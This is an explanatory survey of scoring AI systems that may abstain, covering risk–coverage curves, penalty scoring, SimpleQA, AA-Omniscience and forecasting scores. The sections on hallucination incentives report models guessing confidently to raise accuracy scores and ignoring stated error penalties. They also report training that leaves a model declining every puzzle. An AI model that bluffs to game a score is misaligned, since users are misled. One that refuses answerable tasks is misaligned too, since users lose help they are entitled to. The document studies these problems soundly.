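To test whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues rescored an existing benchmark that compares 13 ways of computing a confidence score on six image datasets, from wildlife photographs to tissue slides. The three best methods changed on five of the six datasets when the AUGRC replaced the AURC. The rankings were stable enough across 500 random resamples of each test set that chance is unlikely to explain these changes.

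The clearest case is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where one method rose from eighth place to third. Its AURC was worse than a rival's, even though the rival had lower accuracy and a worse ordering, because of a handful of its 446 errors, the ones it was most confident about. The researchers inspected the most confident errors of both methods and found images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. The AURC is therefore especially sensitive to mistakes in the answer key, since a good system will be confident and right on some questions where the key is wrong.

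Separate tuning caused some of the reported changes in ranking. On the BREEDS dataset, a different method rose from seventh place to second, but the researchers had tuned the methods separately for each measure. With the same settings for both measures, that method ranked first by AURC and second by AUGRC. The CIFAR-10 result holds whether the settings are shared or tuned separately.

The AUGRC is the better default for ranking systems, but the AUROC is enough for comparing confidence scores for the same model. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on the diagnosis of rare diseases, points out that the model's accuracy is the same whichever score is used, so the AUGRC must rank the scores exactly as the AUROC does.

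A buyer who already knows what coverage they need should read the curve at that coverage instead of averaging over the whole curve. They could also average over only the range that matters, which Traub and colleagues allow for. System B's three most confident answers are all right, while A gets one of its top three wrong, so someone who will use only the top 30% should choose B despite its AUGRC. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a system's area looks good because it does well at 50–70% coverage, but it does worse than its rival at the 80% the operator uses.

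Both areas also weight all errors equally unless the evaluator chooses a different loss. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage but differ in how much harm their errors cause. An evaluator can distinguish such systems with a score that assigns a value to each outcome.

### Comparing systems at matched coverage

The error rates of two systems are hard to compare if one answers far more tasks than the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% of questions. The second model might match the first's accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, but one accuracy figure for each model, measured at different coverage, isn't enough to tell. The evaluator has to measure both systems' error rates at the same coverage.

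Comparing two systems at the same coverage is easy if both give confidence scores, because the evaluator can plot each system's error rate against coverage and read both curves at the same point. Some systems, however, only answer or decline. Developers increasingly train language models to say "I don't know", and such a model gives one point instead of a curve. If the other system gives confidence scores, the evaluator can still compare the two at that point's coverage. Suppose system X answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 wrong, an error rate of 15%. System Y answers all 1,000 with confidence scores and gets 250 wrong, an error rate of 25%. The evaluator keeps Y's 600 most confident answers, breaking any ties at random, and finds 72 errors among them. At 60% coverage, Y therefore has the lower error rate, 12% against 15%. X's error rate at other levels of coverage remains unknown.

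Zhang and colleagues used this procedure in October 2026 to see whether training a model to abstain works better than setting a threshold on its confidence. They tested three training methods on three small open models and three sets of factual questions. R-Tuning trains a model on examples that end with a statement of whether it is sure. TruthRL rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a reward in between. UCPO is a variant that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

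Zhang and colleagues compared each method with two kinds of threshold. For the first, they left the original model unchanged, drew ten more answers to each question, and used semantic entropy, which treats disagreement in meaning among the answers as low confidence. For the second, they trained the model only to answer more accurately, then used a small classifier that reads the model's internal state to estimate whether an answer is right. The table gives error rates on answered questions, averaged over the nine pairs of model and question set. Coverage is the same within each row but differs between rows.

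| Trained method | Error rate of the trained method | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (abstention reward of 0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A simple threshold on the original model beat two of the three trained methods. TruthRL beat the simple threshold by 4.4 points, and Zhang and colleagues worked out why by splitting the error rate into parts:

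r = r₀/c − g − ((1 − c)/c)·m.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions, c is coverage, and m is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. The term g is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, as a share of answered questions. When g is zero, the equation is the identity behind the overstatement formula, solved for r.

TruthRL and the semantic entropy threshold were about equally good at choosing what to decline, with m averaging 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the threshold. TruthRL's advantage came from g, which averaged 5.1 percentage points. The training had mostly taught the models to answer better, but someone comparing only error rates would have concluded that it taught them when to abstain.

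Applying the threshold after accuracy training gave a lower average error rate than all three trained methods. The difference was 8.1 points for R-Tuning, 9.4 for UCPO, and 1.5 across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards. The threshold had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower on average, so these results don't establish which of the two is better in general.

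Zhang and colleagues excluded from the comparison's denominator every question on which any method produced a malformed or endlessly repetitive output, because such an output has no meaningful confidence score. They observed that these failures came mostly from models before training, and that counting them as errors might have made their own approach look better than it was. As with failed starts in agent benchmarks, the exclusion is suitable for comparing ability but not for choosing a system to deploy.

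An evaluator can sometimes rank two systems even if neither gives confidence scores. If one system has both higher coverage and a lower error rate, it is also better at the other's coverage, because withholding some of its answers at random would lower its coverage to match without changing its expected error rate. If one system has higher coverage and the other has a lower error rate, the evaluator needs more information to rank them.

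An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence from outside, for instance by asking each question several times and measuring agreement. Zhang and colleagues fitted a classifier to the answers that TruthRL did give, which produced part of a curve. The curve stops at the model's own coverage because there are no answers to score for the questions it declined. Retraining the model with a different reward for abstaining is a poor substitute, because the three versions of TruthRL spanned less than five points of coverage in eight of nine settings.

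Systems with the same coverage can differ in how well they choose their questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, a model decided before each mathematics problem whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. After one kind of training, it could solve 81.8% of the problems and kept 82.4%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its decisions were right, because it kept some problems it couldn't solve and handed off others it could. With another kind of training, 87.8% of the decisions were right.

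### Selective forecasting of time series

A system that forecasts a time series (a sequence of measurements such as monthly visitor numbers) can also decline to issue a forecast. Forecast errors vary in size, so selective risk becomes the average error of the forecasts issued. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (2026) defines the goal as the lowest average error at a required coverage, which amounts to matched comparison.

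Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for deciding which forecasts to withhold in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*. An obvious rule is to withhold forecasts with wide prediction intervals, the ranges likely to contain the outcome, since a wide interval suggests doubt. Their own rule uses a second model to predict how large the error will be compared with other errors on the same series, based on the series' recent shape, such as its trend and seasonality. This model can run before the forecaster does. The table gives results for one neural forecaster on monthly tourism data, with errors relative to the size of the numbers. The last column shows the results of withholding the forecasts that turned out worst, which nobody could do in advance.

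| Target share of forecasts withheld | Learned rule | Interval width | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.267 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| 20% | 0.249 | 0.304 | 0.214 |
| 40% | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.172 |

The learned rule cut the error by a quarter with a target of withholding 40% of forecasts. Withholding the forecasts with the widest intervals made the error worse at every level, because on this data those forecasts tended to be more accurate. On quarterly tourism data, withholding by interval width lowered the error slightly, from 0.272 to 0.259. Abstention doesn't automatically make a record look better, so an evaluator has to measure whether a system's confidence tracks its errors on the data in question.

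The learned rule ranked forecasts less well when Inácio and colleagues applied it directly to a new collection of series. Its ranking largely recovered after further training on earlier data from that collection. The table shows results after that training.

### Tuned thresholds, small samples and changing tasks

An operator who tries many thresholds on the test tasks and publishes the best result will overstate the system's reliability. Suppose a system has a 20% error rate and confidence scores unrelated to accuracy. Its five top-ranked answers still have about a one-in-three chance of all being correct, in which case its risk curve starts with a stretch of zero risk. If the operator sets the threshold there, the published error rate will be zero, but about twenty of the next hundred answers above the threshold will be wrong.

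The operator should instead choose the threshold on calibration tasks and report results on tasks not used to choose it. *SIFT* (2026), which applies this idea to checks on a model's reasoning, gives a procedure with a guarantee. For each candidate threshold, the evaluator counts the answers above it and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true selective risk. The evaluator picks the lowest threshold whose limit meets the target, which gives the most coverage.

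To show with 95% confidence that selective risk is at most 5%, an operator with a single threshold needs 59 answers without an error. If the operator tries 20 thresholds and divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong conclusion equally among them, each threshold needs 117 error-free answers. These guarantees assume that future tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

Small samples are a particular problem at the left end of the curve, where so few answers remain that even a correctly calculated accuracy can be uninformative. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, tested whether a model's solution is more likely to be right when its uncertainty falls at every step of its reasoning. For one model, uncertainty fell at every step in only about three of 500 mathematics solutions, or 0.6% coverage. Accuracy on these solutions was an estimated 10 percentage points higher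 than on the rest, but the 95% interval ran from 26 points lower to 78 points higher.

The AURC gives these few answers a large influence. Zhou and colleagues prove that its usual estimate is generally biased in finite samples but converges on the true value as the sample grows. Some researchers leave out part of the curve, and their choice of range can affect the result. Cochran compared two confidence signals in eight combinations of model and test, and one signal did better in six or seven, depending on which range the AURC covered. An evaluator should use the same range for every system, state it, and report the number of answers used to calculate each point.

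Even a well-chosen threshold gives different coverage and selective risk when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a support agent answers 90% of easy tickets and 30% of hard ones, and gets 4% of its easy answers and 20% of its hard answers wrong. If 80% of the test tickets are easy, coverage is 78% and selective risk is 5.2%. If only 40% of the customers' tickets are easy, the same agent with the same threshold has 54% coverage and 9.3% selective risk. With separate figures for easy and hard tickets, a buyer could recalculate both numbers for their own mix.

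That repair fails if the new tasks also make the confidence scores unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret images of the Earth's surface under increasingly severe changes to the data. Abstaining on the 10% of images where the models were least confident raised accuracy at first, but the gain disappeared as the changes became more severe, and abstaining lowered accuracy for the most overconfident models. The models made errors with high confidence, so the threshold did not exclude those errors. The excess AURC, which is the AURC minus its best possible value for the same accuracy, rose from 0.038 on unaltered images to 0.187 on altered ones.

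Operators therefore have to keep measuring both numbers after deployment. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) checks whether coverage on new data stays within a set tolerance of its target. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), on language models that make decisions, sets one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately altered data, then uses the stricter one. This produced the fewest breaches of the error limit in its experiments, but the finding was post hoc and needs confirmation. The paper also advises operators to publish coverage alongside the number of breaches, because a system that declines every task never breaches the limit.

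## Scoring "I don't know" against right and wrong answers

Most leaderboards publish a single score for each system instead of a curve, so the evaluator has to decide how to score abstentions. Two common methods are to ignore abstentions and report accuracy on answered tasks, or to count them as wrong and report accuracy over all eligible tasks. Two others are to give abstentions zero points and subtract points for errors, or to replace each abstention with whatever would happen by default if the system gave no answer.

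The choice can determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose an insurer tests two systems on whether to pay or reject each of 100 claims. System A decides 70 claims, gets 63 right and abstains on the other 30. System B decides all 100 and gets 80 right. Of the 30 claims on which A abstained, the insurer should pay 20 and reject 10.

| Treatment of abstentions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
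| Ignored | 90% | 80% |
| Counted as wrong | 63% | 80% |
| Zero points, an error costs 1 point | 56 points | 60 points |
| Zero points, an error costs 3 points | 42 points | 20 points |
| Default: pay the claim | 83% | 80% |
| Default: reject the claim | 73% | 80% |

Each system leads in three of the six rows. Using a default makes sense if something automatic happens to a declined claim, for instance if the insurer pays any claim nobody rejects within 30 days. Penalizing errors makes sense if the evaluator can say how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

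### The break-even rule and Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p·1 + (1 − p)·(−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if this expression is positive. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

answer only if p > λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of λ = 1 for wrong answers, a system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The break-even confidence rises to 75% with λ = 3 and to 90% with λ = 9. With λ = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so λ = 1/3 gives blind guessing an average score of zero.

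*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls λ/(1 + λ) Chow's threshold, after Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can refuse. Chow's rule is easiest to understand in terms of costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs E and a refusal costs R. Answering then has an expected cost of E(1 − p), which is below R when

p > 1 − R/E.

If an error costs a company $50 and a human check costs $5, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The break-even rule gives the same threshold. Compared with refusing, a right answer saves $5 and an error loses another $45, so λ is 45/5, or 9. An evaluator can calculate λ from real costs this way instead of picking a round number.

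The average score per eligible task equals the share of eligible tasks answered correctly minus λ times the generalized risk (the quantity that the AUGRC averages over coverage). It is positive only if accuracy on answered tasks is above λ/(1 + λ). Below that accuracy, the system would have scored better by declining every task.

A system can have a positive total score even when some of its answers lower that total. With λ = 3, an answer that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.80, and one that is 60% likely has an expected score of −0.60. The expected total for giving both answers is 0.20. Declining the second question would raise it to 0.80.

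The rule needs accurate probabilities, whereas a risk–coverage curve only needs the system to rank answers correctly by confidence. A system that reports 90% confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time will answer under λ = 3 and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) used it to compare GPT-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini, both now long out of date. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are derived from them.

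| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 1/3 | 13 | −1 |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 3 | −56 | −201 |

Overall accuracy is two points higher for o4-mini than for GPT-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini also made 49 more errors per hundred questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore scores better once λ exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. (OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the true crossover could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06.) A user would be better off with o4-mini only if they were willing to accept about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

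GPT-5-thinking-mini would have matched o4-mini's accuracy if it had guessed on the 52% of questions it declined and got one in 26 of those right.

With λ = 1, both models score below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The gap between 46% and 24% is hard to interpret because the models answered such different shares of the questions. If all of o4-mini's right answers were among its most confident 48%, it would be right on half of them, slightly more often than GPT-5-thinking-mini at the same coverage. GPT-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors as OpenAI ran the two models, but the figures can't establish which was better at recognizing its own errors.

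### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the comparison reflects a general problem. Their paper, which OpenAI's post summarizes, starts from the λ = 0 case of the break-even rule, where a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A guess then never scores worse than an abstention, and they prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but it has no chance if it says "I don't know."

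Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding separate tests for hallucination (confident false statements) won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

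The proof doesn't establish that benchmarks made current models guess, but there is good experimental evidence that training on rewards of this kind produces guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of one small model on logic puzzles with different values of λ. The copy trained with λ = 0 almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Copies trained with λ between 1 and 5 abstained on 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones, and got fewer than 2% wrong.

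Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. This penalty is the break-even rule solved for λ. The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make the break-even point 67%. Human exams have used the same idea, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

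Stating the target in the instructions lets a model adjust how cautiously it answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a bold model will score best when the penalty is small but lose to a more cautious one when it is large. If the penalty is stated, a single model could adapt and score best at every target. Kalai and colleagues accept that the targets would be somewhat arbitrary, and that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and can't credit a hedged or partly right answer.

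The 2026 *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calls this an "open rubric" but gives t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering has an expected score of p and abstaining always scores t, so the break-even point is still p = t.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The *Nature* version also includes an experiment, described in the notes that accompany its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models…"*. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the SimpleQA questions with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The prompt stated the scoring rule in one condition and contained only the question in the other. The researchers also tried asking each question twice and recording "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed.

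*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that, under stated rules, all four models abstained more as the target rose, as the proposal requires. But at targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a program that always abstains, so they were still answering many questions they should have declined.

Other researchers found that models responded even less to stated penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score on questions from mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong, even when the penalty was 100 points and an answer was worth giving only if it was at least 99% likely to be right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that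 models kept answering under high penalties, and that explicitly telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made a negligible difference.

Moon's main objection is that a rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is applying the stated target. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on trivia and other factual questions. With a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points.

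Without the extra line, the higher target reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 50% target should not answer it at a 90% target unless its confidence has changed. For one of the twelve versions, up to 40% of questions had this inconsistency.

A model could fail such a test because it misjudges its confidence or because it doesn't compare that confidence with the target. Moon separated the two by giving the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, then asking whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where exact compliance scores 1 and ignoring the target scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. The small models therefore failed at the comparison even when they didn't have to judge their own confidence. The leading models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the target, so this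 result may not extend to them.

These findings weaken the open rubric as a test of whether a model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong, because the score also depends on how well the model follows an unusual instruction. The case against plain accuracy still stands. An evaluator can avoid relying on instruction-following in this way by collecting an answer and a confidence score for every question, then applying the break-even rule outside the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that this raised scores under high penalties. But the confidence scores need recalibrating first, and Moon found that the recalibration may not carry over to new questions. A threshold calibrated on one trivia set and applied to another did worse at the 75% target than telling the models that they could reply "I abstain".

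The evaluator also has to decide which replies are abstentions. A reply such as "I'm not certain, but possibly Lyon" could count as an answer or an abstention. Moon compared a grading model's judgment with a simple rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one model with λ = 3, the two methods gave scores that differed by 0.27 points per question.

Training on a penalty changes behavior more than stating one, but it can also teach a model to stop answering. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the copy trained with λ = 20 declined every puzzle. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes a similar drift toward answering nothing and attributes it to how the training method updates the model. Results were better on competition mathematics, where raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised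 accuracy on answered problems from 88.6% to 95.8%. At λ = 10, the model declined about a third of the problems.

No single copy of the puzzle model was best under every penalty. The copy trained with λ = 0 had the highest score when errors carried no penalty, at 0.84 points per puzzle, but scored −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points. The copy trained with λ = 10 scored 0.56 at that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on mathematics to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues hoped a model could. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and did not match the copies trained for particular penalties. A leaderboard should therefore publish the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, so readers can calculate the score for their own λ.

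### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent current leaderboard that penalizes errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search tools, and the instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model sorts the responses into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The headline score, which runs from −100 to 100, is

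index = 100·(c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

This is the penalty score with λ = 1, so answering pays above 50% confidence. A partially correct answer scores zero, like an abstention.

In the first results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its index was roughly −10 because it got about 49% of the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. A program that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36 models, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

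Scores have risen a lot since then. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so easier questions can't explain the rise. The Fable entry is labeled "Default Fallback", so its figures may include another model's answers to requests that Fable declined.

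Subtracting the index from the accuracy shows that Fable gets about 12% of all questions wrong. With λ = 9, those errors would subtract 108 points per hundred questions and right answers would add 79, for a total of −29. So for a user who needs 90% confidence, even the leading model would score worse than one that never answers, unless it abstained more often when told about the higher penalty.

The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is

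hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Many readers will mistake it for the share of answers that are false, which can be very different. The first row of the table uses Fable's approximate figures, assuming it gave no partially correct answers. The other two models are invented.

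| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Cautious model | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 29% | 12 |
| Nearly silent model | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1% | 33% | 1 |

The model with the highest hallucination rate gives the most reliable answers, and its rate is high because it has so few questions left on which to abstain. The model that answers almost no questions has the lowest rate even though a third of its answers are wrong, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

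Something like the last row probably explains a result from September 2026. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, followed by a model at 12%. The rate implies that MiniCPM5-1B gave wrong answers to at most one question in a hundred. The questions are meant to need an expert, and even the most accurate model on the list was right on only 67% of them, so a model this small must have declined nearly all of them or given only partial answers.

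Capable models can also have low rates, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is abstaining. On version 1.1, two models from Google's Gemini 4 family have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, at 8%. Readers need to know a model's accuracy to interpret its rate.

### Default verdicts in a citation checker

The fourth choice, replacing abstentions with a default, can change a published score by as much as a better model would. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests software that checks whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. Its benchmark mixes real references with false ones, which are either invented or contain altered details, such as wrong author names. It reports F1, which combines the share of false references that a checker flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect checker scores 1.

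One of the checkers is Kim and colleagues' own program, bibtex-updater. It looks up references in databases and abstains if it can't confirm them. On the main public set of 1,119 references, it abstained on 154, a coverage of 86%. Kim and colleagues scored the program in three ways.

| Treatment of abstentions | False references flagged | Real references wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% | 0.971 |
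| Treated as real | 82.0% | 5.1% | 0.880 |
| Treated as false | 98.7% | 14.0% | 0.937 |

The published rates imply that about two thirds of the 154 references were fake. If an editor accepts every reference the program leaves undecided, most of the fakes that get through will be among them. About 50 real references will be wrongly rejected if the editor instead rejects all the undecided ones. Counting every abstention as an error, as the intention-to-diagnose rule does, would lower F1 further, to about 0.85.

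Claude Opus 4.7 gave a verdict on every reference, so its F1 is 0.890 however abstentions are scored. It scores below bibtex-updater if the evaluator leaves abstentions out or treats them as false, but above it if the evaluator treats them as real. The main results in *HALLMARK* leave out abstentions by language models but treat those by bibtex-updater as real, so bibtex-updater's F1 of 0.880 appears beside scores calculated under a more generous rule. Kim and colleagues disclose this, and they exclude their own program from the ranking because they developed it alongside the benchmark.

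The way of scoring abstentions that works best on a benchmark can be a bad choice in use. More than half of the references in this set are false, but Kim and colleagues estimate that around 2% are false in real submissions. Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references, of which 200 are false, and the program's error rates stay the same. If the organizers treat abstentions as real, they flag 164 false references and about 500 real ones. If they treat abstentions as false, they flag 197 false references and about 1,370 real ones. Treating abstentions as false gives a higher F1 on the benchmark, but here it would catch 33 more false references and wrongly flag about 870 more real ones.

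Passing the undecided references to another system worked better than either default. Kim and colleagues gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search databases, and flagged any references it also left undecided. F1 rose to 0.980, and only 3.7% of real references were wrongly flagged. Developers of checkers that can abstain should publish how many undecided references were false and how many were real. An editor can then use those counts and the usual results to calculate a score that reflects how their own journal handles undecided references.

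## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A forecaster who gives probabilities can improve a published score without ever saying "I don't know", simply by choosing questions whose answers are nearly certain. Suppose an event has a true probability of p and the forecaster states exactly p. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers only questions with a true probability of 5% expects a Brier score of 0.0475, while one who answers only questions with a true probability of 40% expects 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster looks about five times as good, even though neither could have expected a better score on the questions they chose.

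Choosing easy questions can outweigh a lack of skill. Stating f when the true probability is p adds (f − p)² to a forecaster's expected score. Someone who says 20% on every 5% question overstates the probability fourfold but still has an expected score of 0.07, far better than the perfect forecaster's on the 40% questions. *An IRT forecasting model* makes the same point about human forecasters, whose apparent expertise can rise or fall with the events they choose to forecast.

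Researchers sometimes compare Brier scores across different question sets. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares a score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 model with human crowd scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two earlier papers. The paper warns that such scores are not directly comparable, but treats them as a broad guide to accuracy. They are a poor guide when the gaps are this small, because a slightly different mix of questions could produce either gap.

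How hard it is to beat 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, depends on the questions. If only 20% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who knows only that and always says 20% scores 0.16. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* therefore compares each model with the base rate, the share of events in the set that happened.

### Using only the questions both forecasters answered

The simplest remedy is to compare two forecasters on the questions both answered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* does this for each pair of models. It averages the difference between their Brier scores across the shared questions, then recalculates that average on many random resamples of the questions to see how much it could vary by chance. An unusually hard question raises both scores, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference.

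Comparing forecasters only on the questions they all answered discards data. scoringutils' *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, gives an example in which four models forecast Covid-19 cases and deaths, but one of them never forecasts cases. Keeping only the targets that all four models covered removes every question about cases. The evaluator can instead keep targets that at least three of the four covered, but then the models' average scores are again based on different questions.

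Comparing models two at a time, on the questions both answered, loses less data than using only the questions every model answered, but the results may not produce a consistent ranking. Model A could beat B on the politics questions they share, B could beat C on economics, and C could beat A on sport. The shared questions may also be the easy ones. If A skips every hard question and B answers them all, the comparison gives B no credit for answering the hard ones.

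Some forecasters have no questions in common. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out that this is true of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark the three help run. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. To compare them, an evaluator has to estimate how hard each question was.

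### Metaculus's Peer score

Metaculus judges how hard a question was from the other forecasters' results on it. It starts with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and those of the other forecasters. The table shows an invented question with three forecasters.

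| Forecaster | Probability given to the actual outcome | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.223 | +49 |
| B | 60% | −0.511 | +6 |
| C | 40% | −0.916 | −55 |

The Peer scores on any question add up to zero. If the outcome had been more surprising and the three probabilities had been 40%, 30% and 20%, the Peer scores would have been the same, because only the ratios between the probabilities matter. Forecasters therefore gain nothing from a question that is easy for everybody, but they do gain from weak opponents. A Peer score of +10 against hobbyists can't be compared with +10 against professionals for this reason.

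Metaculus also averages scores over time. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and the time before the first forecast scores zero. Metaculus's example uses its Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a 50% guess instead of with other forecasters. A forecaster skips the first day of a five-day question, then predicts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth, and the event happens. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

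On Metaculus, "coverage" is the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast. Because it measures time within each question, a forecaster can have 100% coverage on every question they answered while skipping most of the tournament's questions.

If a question resolves early, the remaining days until its scheduled closing date also count as zero. Otherwise forecasters could exploit the bias Lehmann describes in questions that can resolve early only as a yes, by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure as the deadline approached.

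### When skipping a question pays

A Metaculus tournament ranks entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for any question they skipped. Each entrant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and an entrant with a negative sum gets nothing. Metaculus squares the sum to encourage people to forecast early and on every question.

Scoring missed questions as zero penalizes a forecaster who expects positive scores. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built an open-source bot called nostreambot, estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing 10 questions, or 15 points per question. The zeros were a penalty because the bot would probably have done better than its rivals on those questions.

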